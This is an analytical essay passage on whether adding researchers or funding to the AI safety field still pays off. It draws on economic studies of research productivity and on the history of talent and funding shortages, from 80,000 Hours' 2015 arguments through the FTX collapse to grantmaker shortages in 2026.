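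The fall can be steeper if growth has a limit. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, imagined a social movement with 10,000 members that gains 10 a day and will eventually level off at 100,000. Ten extra members bring all its later growth forward by a day. The movement gains a day's work from each of the 90,000 people yet to join. Divided among the ten extra members, that is about 25 years of work each. If the movement will level off at 20,000, each extra member adds about two and a half years of work.

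In general, the years of work a recruit adds to the field equal the number of people still to join divided by the number who join each year. In an AI safety field of 1,100 people that grows by 40 per cent, or 440 people, a year, each recruit adds about nine years of work if the field will level off at 5,000 people and about two if it will level off at 2,000. In a field of 50 growing by 36 per cent a year, the average rate needed to reach 1,100 in a decade, each recruit would have added 275 years with the higher ceiling or 108 with the lower one. The value of a recruit therefore falls 31-fold with the higher ceiling and 53-fold with the lower one, even though the calculation gives every year of direct work the same value. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows where the field will level off.

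Cotton-Barratt concluded that direct work is usually better than recruiting once a movement is relatively mature. He expected the method to overstate the value of recruits, because a new member rarely brings forward every part of the movement's growth, but probably by less than a factor of ten. In a foreword added in 2017, he wrote that he had also left out the cost of communication and coordination in a large movement. For some problems, he thought the best community might be quite small, with most of the people who are very well placed to contribute and few others. Because k/N is always positive, it cannot account for recruits whose marginal value is negative because they take up more of other people's time than they give back.

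### Steering a larger field

Course-setting is different because its value depends on how much work it redirects. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone in a field has an equal say in what it works on. One person among 50 has 2 per cent of the say over 50 people's work, and one person among 1,100 has 0.09 per cent of the say over 1,100 people's work, so each redirects the equivalent of one person's work. As the field grows, each person's share of influence shrinks in proportion to the increase in total work, so the amount each person redirects falls only if the field becomes harder to steer. If established careers and research programmes halved newcomers' influence, for example, each newcomer would redirect half a person's work.

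Early members of a field have an advantage mainly because their choices can keep guiding people who join later. If choices made by the 50 people in the field in 2015 still guided the 1,100 in 2025, each early member influenced the work of 22 people on average. For someone who joined in 2025 to have the same influence, the field would have to grow to 24,200 people and still follow the choices made in 2025. But if each generation of researchers chooses its own topics, the early members influenced only their contemporaries, and someone who joined in 2025 is at no disadvantage.

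The value of redirecting one person's work depends, however, on the topic they move to. If someone leaves a useless project for a topic that most of the field already works on, the gain has fallen in line with k/N. Moving them to a promising topic with five people on it is worth far more. In a large field, the most valuable course-setting therefore probably opens up neglected topics, where the size of the whole field matters much less. People also differ greatly in influence. Someone who decides which projects a large funder supports can redirect more work than any ordinary researcher, and their influence grows with the budget.

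### Where the rule fails

A commenter on Kwa's essay called logarithmic returns "an ignorance prior", a starting assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. People who know something about that structure should adjust the assumption, and several kinds of knowledge would matter in AI safety.

The rule gives the highest marginal value to the first person in a field, who may achieve little alone. A funder may also find nothing to fund. Another commenter on Kwa's essay had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and rejected it because no organisation worked on it. Cotton-Barratt thought returns at the very start of a field could be better than logarithmic. Suppose that the value of another person rises in proportion to a field's size until the field has 100 people, then falls as 1/N. A newcomer to a field of 1,100 is then worth five or six times less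 than a newcomer to a field of 50, rather than 22 times less as the rule implies, because marginal value in the field of 50 has not yet peaked.

When success requires a minimum amount of resources, an addition can be worthless unless it is large enough to reach that threshold. The commenter who wrote about ignorance priors pointed out that when COVID-19 appeared, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have noticeably improved the chance of success, since neither sum could pay for reaching billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a noticeable difference. Early money can still help by attracting more, but that was not needed for COVID-19 because much larger sums were obviously on the way. AI safety may also have thresholds. If a law required an independent examination of every new frontier model before release, and the available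 team could examine only half of them, the law would be unworkable. The people whose addition made it possible to examine the rest would be worth more than those who joined before them.

Other work has no strong diminishing returns. Kwa's example is a pile of rubbish in a back garden, where each lorry-load costs about as much to remove as the last. A reader objected that only so many lorries fit in a garden, but that limits the speed of the work, not its total cost. Testing new AI models is similar. If the number of models doubled, the field could also double in size without lowering the value of another tester.

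The rule fails in a different way for a problem that a single insight would solve. Cotton-Barratt excluded fields with one dominant discovery from his model of many problems, because their progress comes in a jump. His model of a single problem with a threshold still applies before the discovery, so expected returns are logarithmic even though the actual return is all or nothing. But N should then include only people with a real chance of having the insight. If only 20 of the 1,100 people have that chance, the other 1,080 have not lowered the value of finding a twenty-first person who does. Nobody knows how to begin on some other problems, such as Kwa's example of teleportation, where the most useful researcher might be someone studying another part of physics. If the central problem of AI safety is like that, adding people to existing projects would do little good, whatever the size of the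 field.

Different kinds of work also become crowded at different rates. Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, made this point when people asked whether public attention had ended the neglect of AI safety. He wrote that people focused on the problem do whole categories of work that the wider world does not attempt, and that this work has its own curve of diminishing returns. For example, a thousand new specialists in privacy law would make AI policy look far more crowded without reducing the value of another person who studies whether models conceal their goals. The same applies within the field. If one topic has 400 people and another has five, a newcomer adds 80 times as much value to the smaller topic as to the larger one, provided that both have the same k. They may not, since some topics are small because they are unpromising.

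The value of k can also change over time. Under logarithmic returns, marginal values are equal when resources are in proportion to k. This is why a commenter on *Is AI safety still neglected?* wrote that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as engineered pandemics and other biological risks, it should receive ten times the resources. By the same reasoning, a field should grow when its problem becomes more serious. Suppose someone put the chance of dangerously capable AI within 15 years at 5 per cent in 2015 and at 50 per cent in 2025. If the value of safety work is proportional to that chance, k has risen tenfold, and a newcomer is worth 2.2 times less than in 2015 instead of 22 times less. Between 2022 and 2025, when McAleese's count rose from 400 to 1,100, k would have had to rise 2.75-fold for the value of a newcomer to stay the same. However, a higher chance of danger does not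 always raise k by as much, because extra work does most good when the outcome is still uncertain. People who come to believe that disaster is almost certain should expect less from a newcomer than people who are unsure whether it will happen.

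## What happens in other sciences when researcher numbers rise

The belief that each doubling of a field brings roughly the same benefit comes partly from the history of other sciences, and computer chips are the best-known case. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

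### Research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever a field produces, divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise is not counted as more researchers. Chip density kept growing by the same percentage each year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. They found sharp declines in other industries, products and firms too. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

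These falls look so steep partly because the measure uses growth rates. Forty years of Moore's law is 20 doublings, which multiply transistor density about a million times. If we measured output as transistors added to each chip, a researcher at the end of the period would have been more than 50,000 times as productive as one at the start. Economists prefer growth rates because they want to explain why incomes keep rising by a steady percentage.

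The same figures also fit logarithmic returns. The 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, and each came with nearly five doublings of density. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure the returns to research, describes this ratio of growth rates as the one Bloom and colleagues use. If every doubling of density is equally valuable, the value gained with each doubling of the workforce was constant.

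It is unclear what the equivalent of a doubling would be in AI safety. Suppose each doubling of the field halves the chance of a catastrophe, starting from 20 per cent. The first doubling cuts the chance by ten percentage points and the second by five. The proportional reduction stays the same, but the value of a newcomer falls to a quarter of its previous level with each doubling of the field, compared with half under logarithmic returns.

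The chip figures also don't show that hiring more researchers made each of them less productive. Perhaps the work was getting harder anyway, and progress would have slowed if the companies had not hired more people. The last engineer hired could then have been well worth the salary, even though research productivity had fallen 18-fold.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that research has become less productive. Over four decades, firms on average obtained more patents for a given amount of research, and a 1 per cent increase in research raised patents by at least as large a percentage as before. But firms' average growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, fell. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

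Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because a firm can split one invention into several patents. But if firms had increasingly done this, the link between patents and productivity should have weakened, and Fort and colleagues found it fairly steady. Although their findings do not overturn the chip case, where engineers can measure progress directly, they suggest that disappointing results across an economy can have causes outside research. AI safety research would similarly seem unproductive if it produced a good method that no AI company adopted.

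### Duplication

Research productivity can fall because the remaining ideas are harder to find, or because more people are looking for the same ones. Charles Jones, an economist and one of Bloom's co-authors, helped develop the model that economists use to separate these causes. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, begins with a simple version, in which the number of new ideas each year is

ν × L × A^φ,

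where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and ν and φ are constants. If φ is positive, past discoveries make researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. If it is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond that holds only 100 fish.

In this version, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Other versions replace L with L^λ, where λ is usually between 0 and 1, to allow for duplicated work. Economists call this duplication the "stepping on toes" effect. It can happen in a patent race, when several firms do the same research in parallel and only the first to finish gets the patent.

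Suppose λ is 0.5. A field that grows from 100 researchers to 200 then produces 41 per cent more ideas a year, so the second hundred add less than half as much as the first. Spreading the work over time avoids some of this loss. If nothing else changes, ten people working for ten years produce about three times as many ideas as a hundred people working for one year, although both groups put in 100 years of work. Ord's argument about serial depth led to a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that some steps have to wait for others.

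The value of a newcomer depends heavily on the exponent. The last column of this table compares a field of 1,100 people (McAleese's estimate for AI safety in 2025) with a field of 50, assuming the stock of ideas doesn't change.

| λ | Extra ideas a year from doubling the field | Fall in a newcomer's value between 50 and 1,100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 per cent | None |
| 0.75 | 68 per cent | 2.2-fold |
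| 0.5 | 41 per cent | 4.7-fold |
| 0.2 | 15 per cent | 12-fold |

The lowest value in the table is close to the average economists have found. *Estimating Idea Production* cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020), which found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, with an average exponent of about 0.2. However, there was some evidence of publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher when researchers measured inputs by labour, so the right exponent for a headcount is probably above 0.2.

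The value of λ determines how much of the fall in computer chip research productivity came from duplication. If λ was 0.2, duplication would have cut productivity per researcher about tenfold as the workforce grew 18-fold, leaving less than a twofold fall for other causes. If λ was 0.5, duplication accounts for a fourfold fall and other causes for another fourfold.

The two causes also call for different responses. Duplication depends on how many people are working on the same thing at once, so telling newcomers what others are already doing can reduce it. Better coordination cannot reverse exhaustion, which depends on what people have already found. Someone who joins later faces the same difficulty even if most of the field has left.

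### Attention in large fields

In Jones's model, a new idea adds to the stock that everyone can use. But researchers can only use ideas they have heard of, and Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that researchers become less likely to hear of a new idea as their field grows. They studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in the Web of Science, a database of academic publications that divides research into 241 subjects. They measured the size of each subject by the number of papers published in it in a year.

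Chu and Evans expected trouble for two reasons. First, readers and reviewers with too many papers to absorb judge new work by its relation to famous work, so authors have an incentive to stay close to it. Second, new ideas compete with one another. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall one at a time, a single grain can start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with each other and none spreads far.

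The citation data matched their predictions. The table gives their estimates for a small field and a very large one.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in successive years | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a paper to reach the top 0.1 per cent, if it ever does | 9 years | Less than 1 year |
| Papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49 per cent | 13 per cent |
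| Papers that rank among the most disruptive 5 per cent | 8.8 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

Papers in large fields are less likely to reach the top at all, and the fall from nine years to less than one means that those that succeed do so before many researchers could have found them by following references. A good paper that needs a decade to gain acceptance has little chance. Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7 per cent to a little over 20 per cent.

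Large fields also tend to be old, which could explain some of this. A new field may try many approaches before it finds a productive one, and that success may then attract more people. Chu and Evans could not rule this out, though they doubted that any early set of papers could guide a field well for many decades. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for the calendar year. A tenfold rise in papers increased the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing.

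Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 is two tenfold steps, which would add 0.18 on this estimate. The difference in the table is 0.49, so size seems to explain well under half of it. The rest seems to come from a field's age or from differences between subjects.

Chu and Evans also found that electrical engineering researchers trained when the field was small mostly did not keep their old reading habits as it grew. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the most-cited 1 per cent. The field's current size affected citations to top papers 16 to 30 times as much as its size when the author first published did.

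### The dispute over disruption

The last two rows of the table rely on an index of disruption, and another study that used such an index has drawn heavy criticism. Each later paper that cites a given paper or any of its references counts as +1 if it cites only the given paper, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these values, so it is close to 1 for a paper that makes earlier work obsolete and close to −1 for one that people cite alongside the work it builds on.

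Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used this index in a 2023 *Nature* paper to study 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They counted citations in the five years after publication and found that the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad area of science.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues attributed the measured decline in disruptiveness to missing data. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, the index can't detect when later papers also cite those references. Every later paper that cites the original therefore counts as +1, and the original gets a perfect score however unoriginal it was. They found that 97 per cent of papers and 78 per cent of patents with perfect scores had no recorded references, although most of the original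 documents did contain them.

These faulty entries also became a smaller share of the data over time, which could lower the average score even if science had not changed. Suppose ordinary papers always average 0, entries without references score 1, and such entries make up 10 per cent of the data from 1950 but only 1 per cent from 2010. The average score then falls from 0.1 to 0.01, or by 90 per cent. When Holst and colleagues removed the faulty entries, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

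Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a statistically and practically significant decline remains even with their critics' own dataset, index and exclusions. They also listed nearly 100 studies that had found a decline with various databases and measures, some of which do not use citations.

Many of those 100 studies may share the same faulty records, so they are not 100 independent tests. But missing references cannot explain results from measures that do not use citations, so some decline seems more likely than none, though its size is much less certain. Even a real decline over time would not show that the number of researchers caused it, because other habits have also changed. For example, if papers list more references than they used to, a later paper is more likely to share one of them, which lowers the score.

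Chu and Evans's data on rankings and citation shares are therefore better evidence of the effect of field size, because they do not depend on the disruption index. Their disruption figures could be misleading if missing references are more common in small fields.

### Small teams and leading scientists

A field can grow by adding teams or by making existing teams larger. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Small teams tended to produce work that disrupted what came before, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Differences in topic and research design explained only a small part of this pattern, and most of it appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams.

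This makes it unlikely that small teams are more disruptive just because original people prefer them. But researchers still choose when to work in a small team, and may do so when they have an unusual idea that needs few people. Wu and colleagues also used the disruption index, so their results may share some of its problems. They thought science needed both small and large teams.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin came closer to an experiment in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared the subfields each had worked in with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. The timing of a death has little to do with how promising a subfield is, so the comparison helps show how the leading scientist's presence had affected the subfield.

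After a leading scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 per cent more, which made up for the collaborators' decline within about five years. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge the scientist while he or she was alive.

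The study shows that a fixed number of researchers can produce different work depending on who leads them. It does not show that subfields would do better without leaders, since collaborators' work suffered and the comparison leaves out the effects of a leader's earlier years. It also concerns the loss of a prominent person, which is a very different change from adding a hundred junior researchers to a subfield.

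### How much carries over to AI safety

None of these studies follows a field from about 50 people to about 1,100. They mostly cover whole industries, countries or established academic subjects, some of them thousands of times larger than AI safety. This difference in size is a particular problem for the duplication exponent, λ. One researcher in a field of 50 may have to design an experiment, write the software for it and raise the money, while a larger field can give each job to a specialist who does it better. While such gains last, λ could be above 1, meaning that doubling the field more than doubles its output.

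The 12-fold fall in the table is therefore not an estimate for AI safety. Duplication still lowers output per researcher, because two people who answer the same question at the same time produce less than two who answer different ones. Safety researchers rarely race for patents, which should reduce duplication, but newcomers can still crowd into fashionable problems.

Running out of new things to discover should be a smaller problem for researchers who test AI models, because developers keep releasing new models that may behave in ways earlier ones did not.

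Whether Chu and Evans's findings apply depends on who needs to read the research. If each of the roughly 600 technical workers McAleese counted wrote two papers a year with no co-authors from the field, they would produce about 1,200 papers. That is near the small end of Chu and Evans's comparison, where rankings still change quickly and papers have years to gain readers. But safety research often has to persuade people who build AI systems, and artificial intelligence is among the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. A safety paper aimed at those readers competes with far more than 1,200 others. Another safety researcher barely adds to that number, so the difficulty of getting noticed is mostly not caused by growth in AI safety itself.

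Citations are also a poor measure of how much harm the research prevents. A field whose citations are concentrated on a few papers could be doing well if those papers matter most. Some safety work also isn't meant to disrupt anything. For example, an evaluator who applies a reliable test to a new model is developing an existing idea, which may be what the job requires. The findings on disruption therefore apply mainly to people who join to try something new.

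The result on team size probably carries over best to AI safety, because much of it comes from comparing the same people in teams of different sizes, whatever the size of their field. It suggests that the value of 50 recruits can depend on where they go. Ten new groups of five are more likely to produce an unfamiliar approach, while 50 extra staff at an established organisation are better placed to carry out a large project already under way.

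## Whether people or money limit the field

New research groups need people and the money to pay them. Opinion in and around AI safety about which is scarcer has changed several times since 2012. People call the field talent-constrained when one more suitable person would add more than the money needed to employ them, and funding-constrained when suitable people and projects go unfunded.

### A person compared with a salary

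80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) defines a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding funding equal to their salary. An organisation with money to spare would normally keep hiring until another worker would add no more value than their salary. A talent gap lasts only if something prevents this, for example if few people have the skill or it takes years to learn.

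Suppose a field's output is √(researchers × money), with money counted in units of $100,000, and a researcher's salary is $100,000. The table compares three such fields.

| | Field A | Field B | Field C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Money | $4 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Output | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Gain from one more researcher | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Gain from another $100,000 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

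A and B produce the same amount, but another researcher is worth about four times their salary in A and a quarter of their salary in B. C is short of both people and money. An extra $100,000 achieves twice as much in C as in A, and an extra researcher achieves twice as much in C as in B.

The field can become more talent-constrained even as each new recruit does less good, because the definition values people in money. Suppose the value of a field is k times the logarithm of its output. In this example, with N people and M units of money, one more person adds k/2N and one more unit of money adds k/2M. Between 2017 and 2025, the number of people in AI safety rose more than tenfold and funding rose more than fiftyfold. On these assumptions, a recruit in 2025 did less than a tenth as much good as one in 2017 but was worth about five times as many dollars, because the good done by an extra dollar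 had fallen even further.

The answer also varies within a field. *Talent vs. funding constraints* compares two hypothetical organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million and has turned away good applicants because it could not pay them. In AI safety, a large company that can pay almost any salary resembles the first, while an independent researcher looking for $30,000 is short of money like the second, so an average across the field would not describe either of them.

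In 2018, 80,000 Hours conceded in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* that its earlier advice had caused confusion, and that fields usually lack specific skills rather than talent in general. For example, employers in a field can reject hundreds of capable graduates and still have nobody who can run a security team.

### Talent gaps and the overhang

In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd, who co-founded the charity, recalled that around 2012 effective altruism had plenty of interested people but very little money. 80,000 Hours paid its first staff about £15,000 a year.

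By 2015, researchers at 80,000 Hours thought that AI safety was short of talented people rather than money. FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had won large academic grants and might not find enough talented researchers to fill the posts. Open Philanthropy had given FLI's grant competition only what it thought the remaining good proposals needed. 80,000 Hours also knew of other rich donors who wanted to fund safety research but saw too few people able to do it. It argued that higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested.

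The grants are documented, but the empty posts were predicted and the donors' opinions were reported second-hand. FLI's competition turned down about 260 applicants. Whether the field was short of money or talent in 2015 depends on how many of them had good ideas. The main evidence is Open Philanthropy's judgement that few did.

80,000 Hours expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. It predicted that donations from effective altruists in well-paid jobs would rise about tenfold within a couple of years, and that Open Philanthropy's giving would grow from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. It knew of nothing that would expand direct work as quickly.

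It also tried to quantify the shortage. It had asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two professors named figures in the millions. In 2017 and 2018 it surveyed organisations in the effective altruism movement about the value of their recent hires, and many gave very large sums. These figures are the closest anyone came to measuring the ratio in the definition, but they probably overstate the value of another applicant. An employer has already selected and trained a recent hire, and losing that person would disrupt colleagues' work. The professors were thinking of an especially good researcher, who would be worth a lot in any field.

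The forecast took longer to come true than 80,000 Hours expected. In its 2021 article *Is effective altruism growing?*, Todd wrote that a couple of years earlier he had wondered whether the trend was reversing. No new donor as large as Good Ventures had appeared, which gave the number of people a chance to catch up with the funding. Very high investment returns then made the existing donors much richer. He called the result a funding "overhang", because committed money had grown faster than the number of people able to use it.

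### The FTX boom and collapse

The overhang grew when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, began to give money away through its foundation's Future Fund. A commenter on *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, a July 2023 post by the safety researcher John Wentworth, wrote that the Future Fund had a lot of money and low standards for giving it out, so more projects started and probably even more people felt encouraged to join the field. According to the commenter, some of the projects did not deserve money, while others were good but had never won a grant because their founders lacked connections or wrote poor applications.

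FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried's fraud left non-profits without grants they had counted on, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* One commenter said that some organisations were afraid to spend even the money they had already received, in case they had to return it. Other funders covered part of the loss, but when several of them opened grant rounds some months later, far more people applied than they could fund.

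This is one participant's reconstruction, and it includes no estimate of how many people joined because of FTX. But it explains why a boom can leave a field with less money per person than before. For example, if grants doubled from $30 million to $60 million a year while the number of people who depend on them rose from 300 to 500, a fall back to $30 million would leave $60,000 per person, compared with $100,000 before the boom.

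### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2023

Independent researchers felt the change most directly through the Long-Term Future Fund. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average passes a threshold. Until November 2022 the threshold was 2.0. The fund then raised it to 2.5 because less money was available across the field, and had raised it again to 2.9 by August 2023 because the fund itself was running short of money. According to the fund's *April 2023* (2023), the first increase alone would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. On 3 July 2023 the fund had about $993,000 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month.

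The Long-Term Future Fund ranked six months of real applications by score and combined them into fictional examples to show donors what their money would fund.

| Money for six months | Threshold | Example of a grant the extra money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year's pay for a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
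| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months' support for a recent master's graduate to study safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year's pay for a computer scientist to change topic after an earlier training grant produced little ($85,000) |

Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, also described a common type of borderline applicant: a student or recent graduate of a leading university who has joined reading groups, shows above-average ability and wants to do independent research, but whose proposal does not excite the managers. Field-building programmes produce many such newcomers. Zhang thought the median applicant of this type would have just passed the threshold used before November 2022 and just missed the threshold that followed.

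In August 2023 Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), appealed for donations to the fund. It wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, of which $6 million was for grants and $200,000 was towards running costs. It expected about $700,000 from individual donors, and Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 they gave. That would bring in $2.1 million, leaving a shortfall of $4.1 million. The $6 million assumed a threshold of 2.5, and the fund would have needed less with a higher one. The shortfall therefore reflected the fund's judgement about which projects deserved support as well as its income.

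The appeal raised about $1.1 million within weeks, or $3.3 million with Open Philanthropy's contribution, and on 13 September Linch wrote that the fund was no longer very funding-constrained. In the same month, he put its remaining gap at $450,000 a month, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023). The two statements are consistent, because $6 million minus $3.3 million leaves $2.7 million, or $450,000 a month for six months. The fund could make its best grants but still had to refuse others it wanted to make. By 21 December donors had used up Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match (Caleb, 2023, *EA Funds organisational update*). But one of the most promising applications that the Long-Term Future Fund had recently turned down that autumn was for only $25,000 to continue research on a language model that plays chess.

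Larger organisations faced a milder funding shortage. A commenter from FAR AI, a non-profit research group, wrote under *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* that the group would still rather hire someone who met its standard than have that person earn money elsewhere and donate, but that the choice was much closer than before. Another commenter noted that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. If large and small grants take a similar amount of work to assess, a funder with too few staff will favour large grants to organisations it already knows.

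Open Philanthropy staff told participants in the same discussion that they had too few grantmakers, the people who find and assess projects to fund. A sceptic answered that Open Philanthropy had also publicly raised its standards, as a funder does when money is limited. Both shortages may have been real, since a funder can have too few staff to spend its budget and still expect less money in later years. Apart from the Long-Term Future Fund's accounts and the grant records, most of the evidence from 2023 was hearsay. Wentworth wrote that he was passing on what grantmakers had told him in casual conversation.

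### Grantmakers and new donors in 2026

By 2026 many people in the field again thought that talent was the main limit. In February, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey and agreed to make their answers public. The organisers reported broad agreement that "talent, not funding" was the binding constraint on AI safety. They based this on memos that participants had written for the meeting, and did not say how many of the memos made the point. The survey did not include a question about it, and instead covered the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, the likely date of human-level AI, and which risks and types of work needed more resources.

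The survey's respondents may have had talent for advocacy and policy in mind more than technical researchers. Asked to choose up to three of 14 types of work that most needed significantly more resources, they ranked advocacy and policy highest, and only 15 per cent of 58 people chose technical safety research. One respondent wanted field-building aimed at experienced people who could start and lead organisations. The group was far from a random sample. A critic guessed that the people the organisers tend to invite represent about 30 per cent of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

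Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made a narrower claim in a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. At those rates, moving the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving planned to spend on AI in 2026 would take between 10 and 33 grantmakers. The organization had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

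The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Fund should stop if it doesn't.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can still need money because it wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving, because its extra spending falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because Coefficient Giving's staff have not had time to reassess it. He also wanted grantmakers to do more than answer applications. They were increasingly identifying work that nobody was doing and recruiting founders for it, which takes much more staff time per dollar. This answers part of the objection, since funding applications more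 quickly would not create missing organisations, but it would still help grantees who are only waiting for a review.

Some evidence for the shortage comes from Coefficient Giving's growth. Julian Hazell, who worked there, reported that its technical safety team tripled in about a year, while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, with roughly the same impact per dollar. The staff numbers and grant totals are measurements, but the impact per dollar is the funder's opinion of its own work. A decision to spend more could also have caused both the hiring and the larger grant total. Coefficient Giving's grants grew sharply again in 2026 despite the shortage, although a few huge grants, such as the one to Resolution, probably need fewer staff than hundreds of small ones.

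Much more money may be coming. All seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer calculated that these pledges would be worth $37.8 billion at the company's valuation of $380 billion, based on a Forbes estimate that each founder owns about 1.8 per cent. Other employees have made pledges too. The amount and timing are uncertain, because share prices can fall, pledges are not legally binding, and newly rich donors often start slowly. Unlike FTX's money, though, the donations would probably not have to be returned. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pathogens, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed afterwards.

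80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) includes a larger estimate, by Nan Ransohoff, that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. The piece discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the former employer of the piece's author. Even $37 billion a year is about equal to the Anthropic founders' whole pledge at the February valuation, so the estimate relies on higher share prices, many other donors, or both. If 5 per cent of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion a year, equal to the total forecast in Manifund's November 2026 list for all funders that year.

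Some organisations could not accept this money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, to protect its independence. The argument 80,000 Hours made in 2015, that funding gaps are easier to fill than talent gaps because anybody's money will do, is weaker when most of the new money comes from people whose employer the field is supposed to scrutinise.

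### What each shortage means for field-building

When grantmakers had money left over, training programmes gave them more promising researchers to fund. Wentworth argued in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* that grants for training and recruitment made much less sense once money ran short. Suppose a fellowship produces 20 extra graduates who are good enough for a grant. If there is money for everyone, the field gains up to 20 workers. If 100 good applicants are already competing for 60 grants, the field gains no extra workers, and the fellowship helps only to the extent that its graduates are better than the applicants they displace.

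The Long-Term Future Fund had given $316,000 to MATS, a research fellowship, but then could not pay for its graduates to continue their research. In the fund's appeal, Linch quotes Oliver Habryka, another of its managers, who saw many of these graduates apply. Habryka thought that their applications were better than usual, and that the next $1.3 million would fund some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Someone had already paid to train these people, so a few months' pay could keep a new researcher in the field, which can be a better use of money than training another fellow when funding is short.

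Funding also changes faster than people can be trained. The Long-Term Future Fund appealed for money about two years after the funding overhang of 2021, and the worst of its shortage eased within weeks. People who start a training programme when money is plentiful may graduate when it is scarce. Organisers therefore need to consider how much money there will be when their students finish, which nobody has forecast reliably. A short gap does little harm to a career of several decades if the graduate can wait, but someone who takes another job may never return.

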